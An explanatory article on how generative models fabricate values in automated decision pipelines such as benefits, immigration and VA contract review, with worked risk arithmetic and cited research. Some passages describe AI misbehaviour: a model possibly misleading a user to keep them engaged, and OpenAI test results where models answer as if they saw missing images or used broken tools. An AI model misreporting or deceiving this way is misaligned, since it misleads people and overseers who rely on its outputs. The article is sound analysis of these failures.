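# Hallucination risk of generative models in automated decision pipelines

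## What fabricated outputs and automated decision pipelines are

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large body of text, images or other material and produces new material of the same kind. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write just as fluently when they lack the relevant information, and some of what they present as fact has no support in the input, in any source or in the world. Such an output is a fabrication, which most people call a hallucination and some researchers call a confabulation.

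Here, an automated decision pipeline is a chain of steps that turns inputs into a decision or an action, in which a generative model carries out at least one step and people exercise little or no judgement at the end. A person chatting with a model can doubt its answer, but in a pipeline there may be nobody to do so.

In February 2026 Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, received a letter refusing her application for permanent residence in Canada. The letter listed her job duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. Adé was a research fellow at McMaster University and, according to The Gleaner's (2026) account of the Toronto Star's reporting, had never done such work or described it in her application. The Slashdot contributor haroldbasset, in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, attributes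 the duties to the immigration department's AI assistant. The Star believed this was the department's first refusal to explicitly mention generative AI.

### Fabrication and other kinds of error

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "confabulation", which it defines as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model generated earlier in the same context. Some commenters told NIST that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both attribute human traits to software. The objection is fair, but "fabrication" as defined above does not imply intent.

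NIST says confabulation may be especially important to monitor in "applications involving consequential decision making." Elsewhere in the profile, it gives employment and lending as examples of such settings. Its medical example is a confabulated summary of patient information that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. NIST also acknowledges that the downstream scale of the problem is hard to estimate because people use these models in so many ways.

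An output can be false about the world or depart from the documents the user supplied, and often it does both. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for language models, illustrates the difference with a model that is given a document saying the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. Asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris. This is true, but *HalluLens* still counts it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

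In Bang and colleagues' second example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the host of the latest Games. They class this as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination, because the answer is out of date but consistent with the model's training data. A glowing description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist is a hallucination by their test, since nothing in the training data supports it.

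Other researchers define hallucination differently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "factuality hallucination" for output that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the prompt. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a test measures.

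To find a falsehood about the world in a decision about a person, a checker needs ground truth, meaning the correct value to compare with the output. For someone's income, that may mean calling the employer. The checker needs only the file to find a departure from the documents. Reading an income off a payslip is a grounded task, meaning that the answer must come from documents given to the model and not from its memory.

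*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, applies the documentary standard. It counts any assertion the document does not support as a hallucination, such as a drug that is not on the prescription or a value for a field the doctor left blank. The exception is a drug's active ingredient, which the model has to infer from pharmacology, so only a wrong inference counts. Benefits work needs a similar exception, because a monthly income calculated from a weekly payslip appears nowhere in the file but is not a fabrication if the arithmetic is right. Strictly speaking, a lucky guess is not a fabrication either, because it is correct, but it should not reassure the office that receives it.

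Outdated data produce a different error, which comes from the input file. If an applicant uploads a payslip from a job that ended in spring, a model can copy the figure perfectly and the income will still be wrong.

Ordinary misreading is closer to fabrication. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in detecting hallucinations about images, reserves the label "invention" for things that are absent from the image and uses "mischaracterization" for visible things that the model describes wrongly. Reading a 3 as an 8 is a misreading, because there was a digit on the page. The two errors are harder to distinguish in newer systems. Conventional optical character recognition (OCR) turns printed characters into text, while vision-language models, which take in images and write text, also draw on learned language patterns. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study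 of historical Uruguayan documents whose title refers to the character error rate, treats that reliance as a possible liability on badly degraded pages. A model could turn a smudge on a payslip into a plausible number, and nobody could tell from the number alone whether the model had misread a digit or invented one.

Deliberate deception is harder to separate from hallucination because the text can be identical. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. The model may lack the information and complete the sentence in a plausible way. It may have been rewarded in training for agreement and be responding to a user who already seemed to believe in the supplement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.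 Shi and colleagues reserve "strategic deception" for the last case. They ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selected the output for that reason.

Shi and colleagues call ordinary hallucination "behavioral deception" because they define deception by its effect on the recipient. The labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) are stricter and exclude mistakes and misreadings unless there is evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. The stricter usage suits decision pipelines better because the two problems need different remedies, even if a refused applicant gets the same letter either way. Shi and colleagues expect changes to training to help against side effects of training, while a system that misleads on purpose needs limits on its objectives.

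### The steps of a pipeline

The running example is an invented benefits office that handles 50,000 applications a month. A generative model extracts each applicant's income from the uploaded documents, and a fixed rule rejects anyone whose income is above a limit.

| Step | What happens | In the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Forms and documents arrive | Applicants upload payslips and bank statements |
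| Extraction or summary | A program pulls values out of the documents or writes a digest of them | The model reads the income |
| Scoring or rule | A score or a fixed rule turns the values into a result | The rule compares the income with the limit |
| Review | A person checks the result, or nobody does | Nobody, in the basic version |
| Action | The result takes effect | A refusal letter or a payment goes out |
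| Record | The system stores the values and the outcome | The income stays on the applicant's file |

A handoff is the point at which one step's output becomes the next step's input. In the office, the handoff between the model and the rule matters most, because the rule receives a number and has no access to the payslip.

Real agencies are building similar systems. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state's health department scans pay stubs with OCR, has people verify the result, and uses an AI "case reader" to review cases in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps) before benefits are paid. The case reader runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for generative and other machine-learning models. The department said that it uses no public-facing generative AI and that staff remain responsible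 for every decision, so it is unclear how much of the case reader is generative. Code for America, a nonprofit that helps states lower their error rates, told StateScoop that AI can extract data from uploaded images of pay stubs, which is the step that the invented office automates. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida's legislators put an AI check of SNAP eligibility into the state's 2027 budget. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that by the end of November, states facing federal penalties for payment errors were spending millions of dollars on untested systems.

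How much a model's output matters depends on what happens after it. A model informs a human decision when it gives an officer material to work from, such as a summary. It recommends when it proposes an outcome that the officer may reject. It acts when its output takes effect without anyone deciding. The model in the benefits office only supplies a number, but in practice it acts, because a fixed rule turns that number into a decision without anyone's involvement.

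Governments disagree about how much of a decision pipeline to call automated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers both full and partial automation. A system falls within the directive if it produces a score, a recommendation or even a summary that an officer sees while deciding on someone's application. Systems that only apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, fall outside it. A system that applies an income limit copied from a regulation might be excluded for the same reason, if one considered only the rule and overlooked the model that supplies the income figure.

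The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, uses a narrower test. The decision must be made without meaningful human involvement and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.

The Adé case is hard to classify under the two tests. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, a briefing note from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), states that officers make all final decisions to refuse. The note bars tools such as ChatGPT from supporting decisions on applications, yet it lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of AI. If an officer relies on such a summary to decide an application, generative AI has supported the decision.

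### How a generative step differs from an older scoring model

Agencies automated decisions long before generative models existed, and the older systems did a lot of harm. In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, a program that looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It treated any discrepancy in the data, however minor, as fraud, and it averaged a claimant's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks. More than 40,000 people faced fraud accusations within two years. Michigan Advance reported that the state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93% of them.

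MiDAS produced something close to invented evidence, since an average can put income in a week when the person earned nothing. But a fixed formula produced the false figure from real entries, so anyone with both could reproduce it. In a similar case in Arkansas, the lawyer Kevin De Liban sued the state over an algorithm that cut home-care hours for thousands of residents. He found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the staff could explain how it worked, and he told Axios that he eventually worked it out alone.

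A conventional scoring model takes fixed fields and returns a number or a category. It can be biased, outdated or badly designed, but it cannot invent a document because it cannot output free text. A generative step can return any text, including an employer, a date and a salary that appear nowhere in the file. Its errors therefore look like evidence, and the next step processes them as evidence by default.

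US bank regulators also treat the two separately. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued jointly in April, replaced guidance from 2011. The version from the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Because the stated reason is novelty, the exclusion only weakly supports the distinction, but it means banks cannot simply apply the new guidance to a generative step.

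### Risk, sensitivity and false alarms

NIST defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. The simplest composite is a product:

risk = probability × consequence

In the benefits office, suppose that the model fabricates the income in 1% of cases and that each fabrication leads to a wrong decision. That makes 500 wrong decisions a month, while the model reads the other 49,500 incomes correctly. Some applicants lose money they are entitled to because the fabricated income is too high, and others get money they should not because it is too low. If each wrong decision causes 400 dollars of harm (another invented figure), the risk is 0.01 × 400, or 4 dollars per application, and 200,000 dollars a month across the office. The average of 4 dollars sounds tolerable because 99 in 100 applicants lose nothing, but a family that the office wrongly refuses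 may be unable to pay the rent.

The consequences also depend on what the model makes up. *RxScribe Bench* rates an invented medication as a direct danger to the patient, an invented clinical value as misleading, and an invented administrative detail as wrong but not dangerous. A deployment is high-risk if a wrong decision can seriously affect someone's health, money, liberty or rights, as it can in the benefits office.

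Official measures can miss wrongful rejections. The federal payment error rate, which determines how much of the SNAP bill a state must pay, does not count them as errors, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by Michigan Advance. If a model fabricated incomes high enough to disqualify applicants, the mistakes could continue for months without changing that rate.

An office that adds a check to its pipeline needs two numbers to judge it. Sensitivity is the share of real fabrications that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. These are shares of very different totals. If the benefits office's check has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 400 of the 500 fabricated incomes and misses 100. It also flags 2,475 of the 49,500 correct ones. Staff then have 2,875 files to review, and about six in seven contain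 no fabrication.

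## Why generative models fabricate, and what in a pipeline triggers it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. After "Gross monthly pay: $", nearly all of the probability falls on digits. If the model has a legible payslip, the probability is concentrated on the right digits. If the payslip is missing, the model still gives each digit a probability based on other text it learned from, so the software can still fill in an amount.

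Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to match the patterns of a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that graders prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) finds a different cause of fabrication in each stage. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

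### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. They divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E. They then imagine a yes-or-no test, half of it genuine training text and half errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is a lower bound on how often the model writes something false:

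err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no "Is-It-Valid" test. The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The proof has two cases. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. If it wrongly rejects valid statements, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model still gives the rejected statements as a group about as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones account for only a little of this, so the rest goes to errors.

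The argument assumes error-free training text, and Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to make fabrication worse. The same bound applies to any model fitted to the distribution of a language, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

The bound is most severe for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and a model that has never seen the date cannot tell the true one from the others. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

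To estimate how much a model has never seen, they count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a sample are one-offs, then about a fifth of what comes next will probably be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from the one-off share sr:

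err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This holds with at least 99% probability. N is the number of training examples, and |E| is 364 for birthdays. With perfect calibration, the 20% shrinks to about 19% for a billion examples and to less than 8% for a million, so the rule of thumb is reliable only for very large training sets.

A benefits applicant's income is a fact of this kind, and the training data almost certainly do not contain it. That hardly matters while the payslip is legible, because the answer is in the input. If the payslip is missing, any figure the model gives is a guess, as it would be for an unknown birthday.

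Mistakes in reading have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials, although the word has only one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the model being poorly suited to the task, since it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can eliminate such errors, but better reasoning cannot supply missing information, such as the pay on a payslip that never arrived.

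Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a table of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Its output would not match the distribution of ordinary text, so its δ would be large and the bound would not rule out an error rate of zero. Post-training can move a model in that direction, which raises the question of why it has not gone further.

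### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, though the researchers suspect that "I don't know" may score below a passable answer containing a hallucination. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to build models that guess.

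OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the model, illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and left about half unanswered. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave far more wrong answers.

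The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50% and 9 points at 90%. (At 75% it is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.) With a target of 50%, and assuming the same answers as before, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4.

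"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding confidence targets, which set how sure a model should be before it answers, to mainstream tests such as SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Another specialised hallucination test would have little influence against dozens that reward guessing. The paper also recommends stating the target openly. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and a bold one when it is low, so developers will never agree on which is better. Ideally the penalty would reflect real harm, but the designers of a general benchmark cannot know what its users will do with an answer. A benefits office can set a realistic penalty because it knows roughly how much harm a wrongful refusal does compared with the trouble of phoning the applicant.

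The incentive to guess follows from simple arithmetic, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much fabrication it causes or train a model under the new scoring. They point out that search does not remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails.

Later work gives the proposal some support. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined when Google's open model Gemma 27B declines to answer. With no threshold in its instructions, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below 38.6%. By the formula above, a test-taker would behave this way if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points. This is better than always guessing, but 38.6% is far too low for a decision about someone's income. The model abstained more often when its instructions set a higher threshold, but that doesn't show that it abstained at the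 right point. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), on stated scoring rules in open models, draws this distinction in its title.

A more serious problem is that penalties of this sort only work when the model has low confidence in its wrong answer, and models are confident in some wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common misconceptions. A model that is 95% confident in a misconception will still give that wrong answer under a 90% confidence target.

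Researchers also dispute the definition of truth used in the mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) builds on Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework and notes that the framework defines truth only as membership in the distribution of documents. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Taken literally, the definition would count a correct reading of a new payslip as a hallucination. This problem affects the 2025 paper less, because that paper allows any set of errors and adds prompts to its mathematical model.

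### How pipelines set off fabrication

The fabrication described here occurs when a model lacks information and answers anyway. Pipelines leave models without the information they need during ordinary operation, usually because of a small, unnoticed fault.

The simplest trigger is a required field with no allowed value for "missing". Suppose the benefits office's software requires a number for monthly income, but the pay line on a scan is illegible. Many systems enforce the format by blocking every token that would break it. If the model gives 95% probability to words such as "The amount is illegible" and 5% to digits, the software blocks the words and scales the digits up to 100%. The model might then output 2,150, which passes the format check, as any number would. The next step receives the number without any sign of the model's uncertainty.

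Truncated input is harder to spot. A model can take in only so much text, and some software cuts long files without warning. If an applicant uploads a three-month bank statement and the last month is cut, the model may add up two months and present the result as the quarter's total, which is wrong but drawn from the file. Or it may fabricate a likely figure for the third month. In both cases the answer looks complete, because the text that reached the model contains no sign of a cut. A contract-review tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs had this fault and read only the opening part of each contract.

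When documents conflict, the model may have two values for a single field. Suppose a payslip shows 1,900 dollars and the bank statement shows a salary deposit of 2,300. If the model returns either figure, a source supports it, but the output doesn't show the conflict. If it returns 2,100, it has fabricated an income that appears in neither document. All three figures are plausible, so the rule that receives one can't detect the problem from the number alone. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) included conflicting evidence in a small test of 50 items on older OpenAI models. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was inadequate eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but also caused needless abstention on 10% of answerable items. GPT-3.5-turbo remained vulnerable to conflicting evidence even with an additional safeguard.

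A prompt can also presuppose its answer. If an office asks a model to "summarise the applicant's undisclosed earnings", the wording implies that there are some. The model may then report a transfer from the applicant's sister as freelance income, and the summary will look normal because it answers what the office asked. OpenAI tested its models on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are underspecified, ill-posed or impossible to answer. In cases that called for abstention, gpt-5-thinking abstained 53% of the time and the earlier o3 44%, a measure known as recall.

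### Failed uploads and the missing-image tests

When an upload fails, the pipeline may still prompt the model for information it no longer has. For example, an applicant's photo of a payslip may arrive as an empty file. The software still asks for the monthly income, and the model returns a made-up number. Later steps don't reveal the failure, because the decision rule only requires a number.

OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often its models answered as though they could see them. It classifies the results as "deception", although a model can fail this test without any intent to mislead. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a rate of 87% for o3 and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. It had trained the newer model on tasks with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The drop fits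 the idea that rewards for guessing cause much of the problem, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, gives the newest results for this test, broken down by how strictly the prompt specifies the form of the answer.

| Model | Strict output requirements | Lenient output requirements |
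|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which the model followed instead of abstaining. Such a prompt has the same effect as a required field in software. It cannot be the whole explanation, since the rate also rose by about 20 percentage points under lenient requirements. GPT-5.1 did no worse with strict prompts than with lenient ones. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may be a worse choice for a pipeline whose instructions don't let it report a missing document.

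An office might not anticipate this, because the same document reports that the rate of deceptive responses in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2. Anyone choosing a model by that overall figure would have upgraded, even though the extraction step could have become much worse at handling empty files. The missing-image rates apply only when the image is missing, so their effect on a pipeline depends on how often uploads fail.

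Failed tool calls can trigger fabrication in the same way. If a model looks up an employer in a register and gets an error message, it can report the failure or make up a plausible entry. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool in its tests, o3 responded deceptively 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. GPT-5.2 did badly with missing images, but its rate with broken tools was 9.1%, about the same as GPT-5.1's, so an office has to test each kind of failure separately.

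Newer models do better on at least one of these tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the models receive a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, though an office cannot estimate from this ratio alone how many failures to expect. OpenAI also ran the test without the standard instructions that it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour.

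Progress has been uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 requested context much less often than GPT-5.2 in health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model fills routine gaps from context and requests clarification when the answer could change the outcome. If the user does not reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This suits an assistant, but in the benefits office nobody is there to reply, and the model cannot identify a gap as consequential unless someone has given it the income limit.

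### Silence, noise and medical transcripts

Speech recognition models can fabricate text when speech is missing from the audio, much as a chatbot can when a document is missing from its input. Whisper, a transcription model that OpenAI released in 2022, converts sound into an internal representation and then writes text token by token, as a chatbot does. The sound largely determines the words when speech is clear, but it determines very little during a long pause or background noise, and the model may continue with whatever words are likely. The transcript then contains a fluent sentence where nobody spoke, in the same format as the real ones.

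*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the speech recognition model Whisper makes up text. The researchers ran recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of a control group through the 2023 version of the model. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. 38% of these fabrications had harmful content, for example because they added violence or made up facts about people. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a knife and several killings to the transcript.

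Fabrications were more common for people whose speech contained longer pauses, which are typical of aphasia. The average rate of 1% therefore understates the risk for these speakers. If a benefits office transcribed telephone interviews, applicants with speech difficulties would have more fabricated statements in their transcripts than other applicants, and some of them would be claiming because of the same disability. The 1% rate is also out of date, since it describes a model from 2023.

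The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a transcription tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper and adapted to medical language. Nabla said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem. The 1% hallucination rate reported in *Careless Whisper* may not apply to the adapted tool, which might do better with medical vocabulary or worse in a noisy ward. Checking would have required the original recordings, which Nabla's tool erased for what the company called data safety reasons. This also meant that doctors who doubted a sentence in the notes could compare it only with their memory.

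## How a fabricated value changes a decision and spreads through later stages

A fabricated value changes a decision only if the correct value would have led to a different one. Suppose the benefits office has an income limit of 2,000 dollars a month, and the model makes up an income for someone who earns 1,200. The rule correctly approves the application if the model writes 1,700, but refuses it if the model writes 2,150. The size of the error matters less than whether it moves the figure across the limit. An applicant who earns 1,990 loses the benefit if the model writes 2,020, an error of 30 dollars, while someone who earns 600 would still qualify if the model overstated their income by 1,000.

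The earlier estimate of 500 wrong decisions a month assumed that every fabrication changes the outcome. For a more realistic figure, suppose that 400 of the 500 affected applicants really earn less than the limit and 100 earn more. Suppose also that the model writes an income above the limit 30% of the time, whatever the truth. Then

wrongful refusals = 400 × 0.3 = 120

wrongful grants = 100 × 0.7 = 70

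The other 310 applicants get the right decision by luck. At $400 per wrong decision, the monthly harm falls from $200,000 to $76,000.

A fabricated income can be any distance from the true one, so the office can miss it by checking only incomes close to the limit. For example, an applicant who earns 1,200 looks like a clear refusal if the model outputs 3,500. Checking only the close cases makes sense for small errors, such as a misread last digit.

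When a payment shrinks gradually as income rises, almost any fabricated income changes it. If the office deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned, a fabricated monthly income that is 200 dollars too high reduces the applicant's payment by 100 dollars a month.

When a person weighs the evidence, no fixed threshold determines whether a false value changes the decision. An office can rerun a rule with the correct income to see whether the result changes, but it cannot do the same with an officer's judgement. In Kémy Adé's case, the false job duties appeared in the refusal letter, so they probably affected the decision. If an officer had read a false detail in a summary and not mentioned it in the letter, Adé would have had little chance of discovering it.

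### The harms and why they stay hidden

| Harm | In the benefits office | Who might notice | Can the office put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal | A made-up income of 2,150 disqualifies someone who earns 1,200 | The applicant, if the letter states the figure | Often, by paying the arrears after an appeal |
| Wrongful grant | A made-up income of 1,700 qualifies someone who earns 2,600 | Perhaps nobody until an audit | Only by reclaiming money that the household may have spent |
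| False record | The decision is right, but the file contains an income the person never had | Nobody until someone uses the file again | Yes, if the office can find every copy |
| Irreversible action | A family loses its home after a refusal | The family, when it is too late | No |

The 310 applicants whom the error did not harm at first still have a false income on record. If a fraud check compares their income next year with the stored figure, it will find a large unexplained difference. Michigan's MiDAS program treated discrepancies of this kind as fraud, so the error could lead to an accusation a year later.

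Fabrications also tend to come in groups, because a pipeline applies the same model and instructions to every file. Suppose an update to the upload software drops the second page of every document, and one large employer prints monthly pay on that page. The model may then fabricate an income for everyone who works there. The fabrication rate could still be 1% across all files, even though it is close to 100% for those employees.

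The office's normal work is unlikely to reveal this. Every figure passes the format check. People who wrongly receive money seldom complain, and people who are refused may assume that the office applied the limit correctly. A reviewer who opens one file at a time sees one plausible income, so only someone who compares many files can see the pattern.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a pipeline with several of these faults. An executive order that February gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran, wrote a tool to pick out VA contracts to cancel. He finished the first version on his second day in the job. ProPublica obtained the code and the results, and reported that the tool labelled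 more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without them.

The tool used OpenAI models in two passes, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, then to judge whether the contract was munchable. Both passes covered only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. According to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts, OpenAI models could accept more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model for which the VA already had a contract.

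The tool's first pass valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The false values totaled about $37 billion. Each might have looked reasonable on its own, but counting the most common values would have exposed the problem. The tool did not need a model for this step, because accurate values were available in public databases such as USASpending.

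ProPublica describes the values as hallucinated, but it also reports causes other than fabrication. In some cases the model misread the page and copied an irrelevant number, and in others the tool supplied an outdated version of the contract. The value 34 million recurred so often that it suggests a common cause, but the model could as easily have copied it from standard wording as made it up. The 1,100 errors therefore cannot all be counted as fabrications.

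The clearest unsupported claim came from the second pass. In the first pass, the model had marked every field for one contract "not found". The second pass still classified the contract as munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and its text described them as critical safety devices. "Not found" is the correct output when an extraction step has no information, but it doesn't prevent errors if the next step can guess what is missing. The tool had no rule to stop such a case, and the second pass treated missing evidence of medical importance as evidence that there was none.

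Other bad results came from the instructions, and a model that never fabricated anything would still have produced many of them. The tool flagged contracts for internet service because the prompt told the model to spare only work that directly supported patient care. The model accurately described these contracts as infrastructure several layers removed from the clinic, then applied the prompt's poor criterion. GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* quotes the reporter Brandon Roberts on the underlying assumption that only people such as bedside nurses are directly involved in care. The tool also labeled more than 500 contracts "munchable" on the ground that VA staff could easily do the work themselves, although the model had no information about staffing. ProPublica found that the prompt's corrections for past errors all dealt with contracts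 the tool had failed to flag, rather than ones it had flagged wrongly.

Lavingia acknowledged errors but said that VA staff later corrected the false values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA also said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before a decision. If so, people decided whether to follow the tool's recommendations, but Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that some of them had little time.

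The tool's effect on cancellations is unknown. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but officials might have chosen the same contracts without the tool. DOGE was already selecting VA contracts for cancellation before Lavingia arrived, so the department's total of nearly 600 cancellations cannot be attributed to his code.

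Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to examine the cancellations and the role of AI in them (Government Executive, 2025), and the review appeared in September 2026. Mordowanec (2026) reports in *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, published by Military.com, that the VA terminated 435 of the 2,210 contract actions under review, worth about $1.1 billion. It reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775. The 2,210 may or may not be the same contracts as the more than 2,000 on the tool's list. If they are, staff appear to have rejected about four in five of the tool's recommendations, which would support Lavingia's account. The number of the 435 terminations that rested on a false value would still be unknown.

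Oliverio (2026), in *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, adds that the department had initially reported 120.9 billion dollars. A gap this large may mean that the department's total included the tool's inflated values, but it could have other causes.

### False numbers in a chain of models

The VA tool had two model steps, and many newer pipelines have more. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false numbers through a chain of four agents (models with assigned roles). A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer used these to write a short report, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never had the filings.

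The chain worked on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts with known answers. After the first stage, a script altered 346 numbers, raising or lowering amounts by 15–40% and shifting percentages by 3–12 points. In Singh and Pawar's example, the script changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates a false 8.3% rise, the writer attributes it to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the report.

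Singh and Pawar tested two ways of finding the errors at each stage. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the correct figures, looked for suspicious claims. A retrieval checker, an ordinary program rather than a model, compared the numbers with reference values.

| Stage | GPT-4o judge | Retrieval checker | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
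| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell by 21 points in total, more than half of it at the first handoff. Checking an altered amount only requires comparing it with the filing, but checking a growth rate requires recalculating it first.

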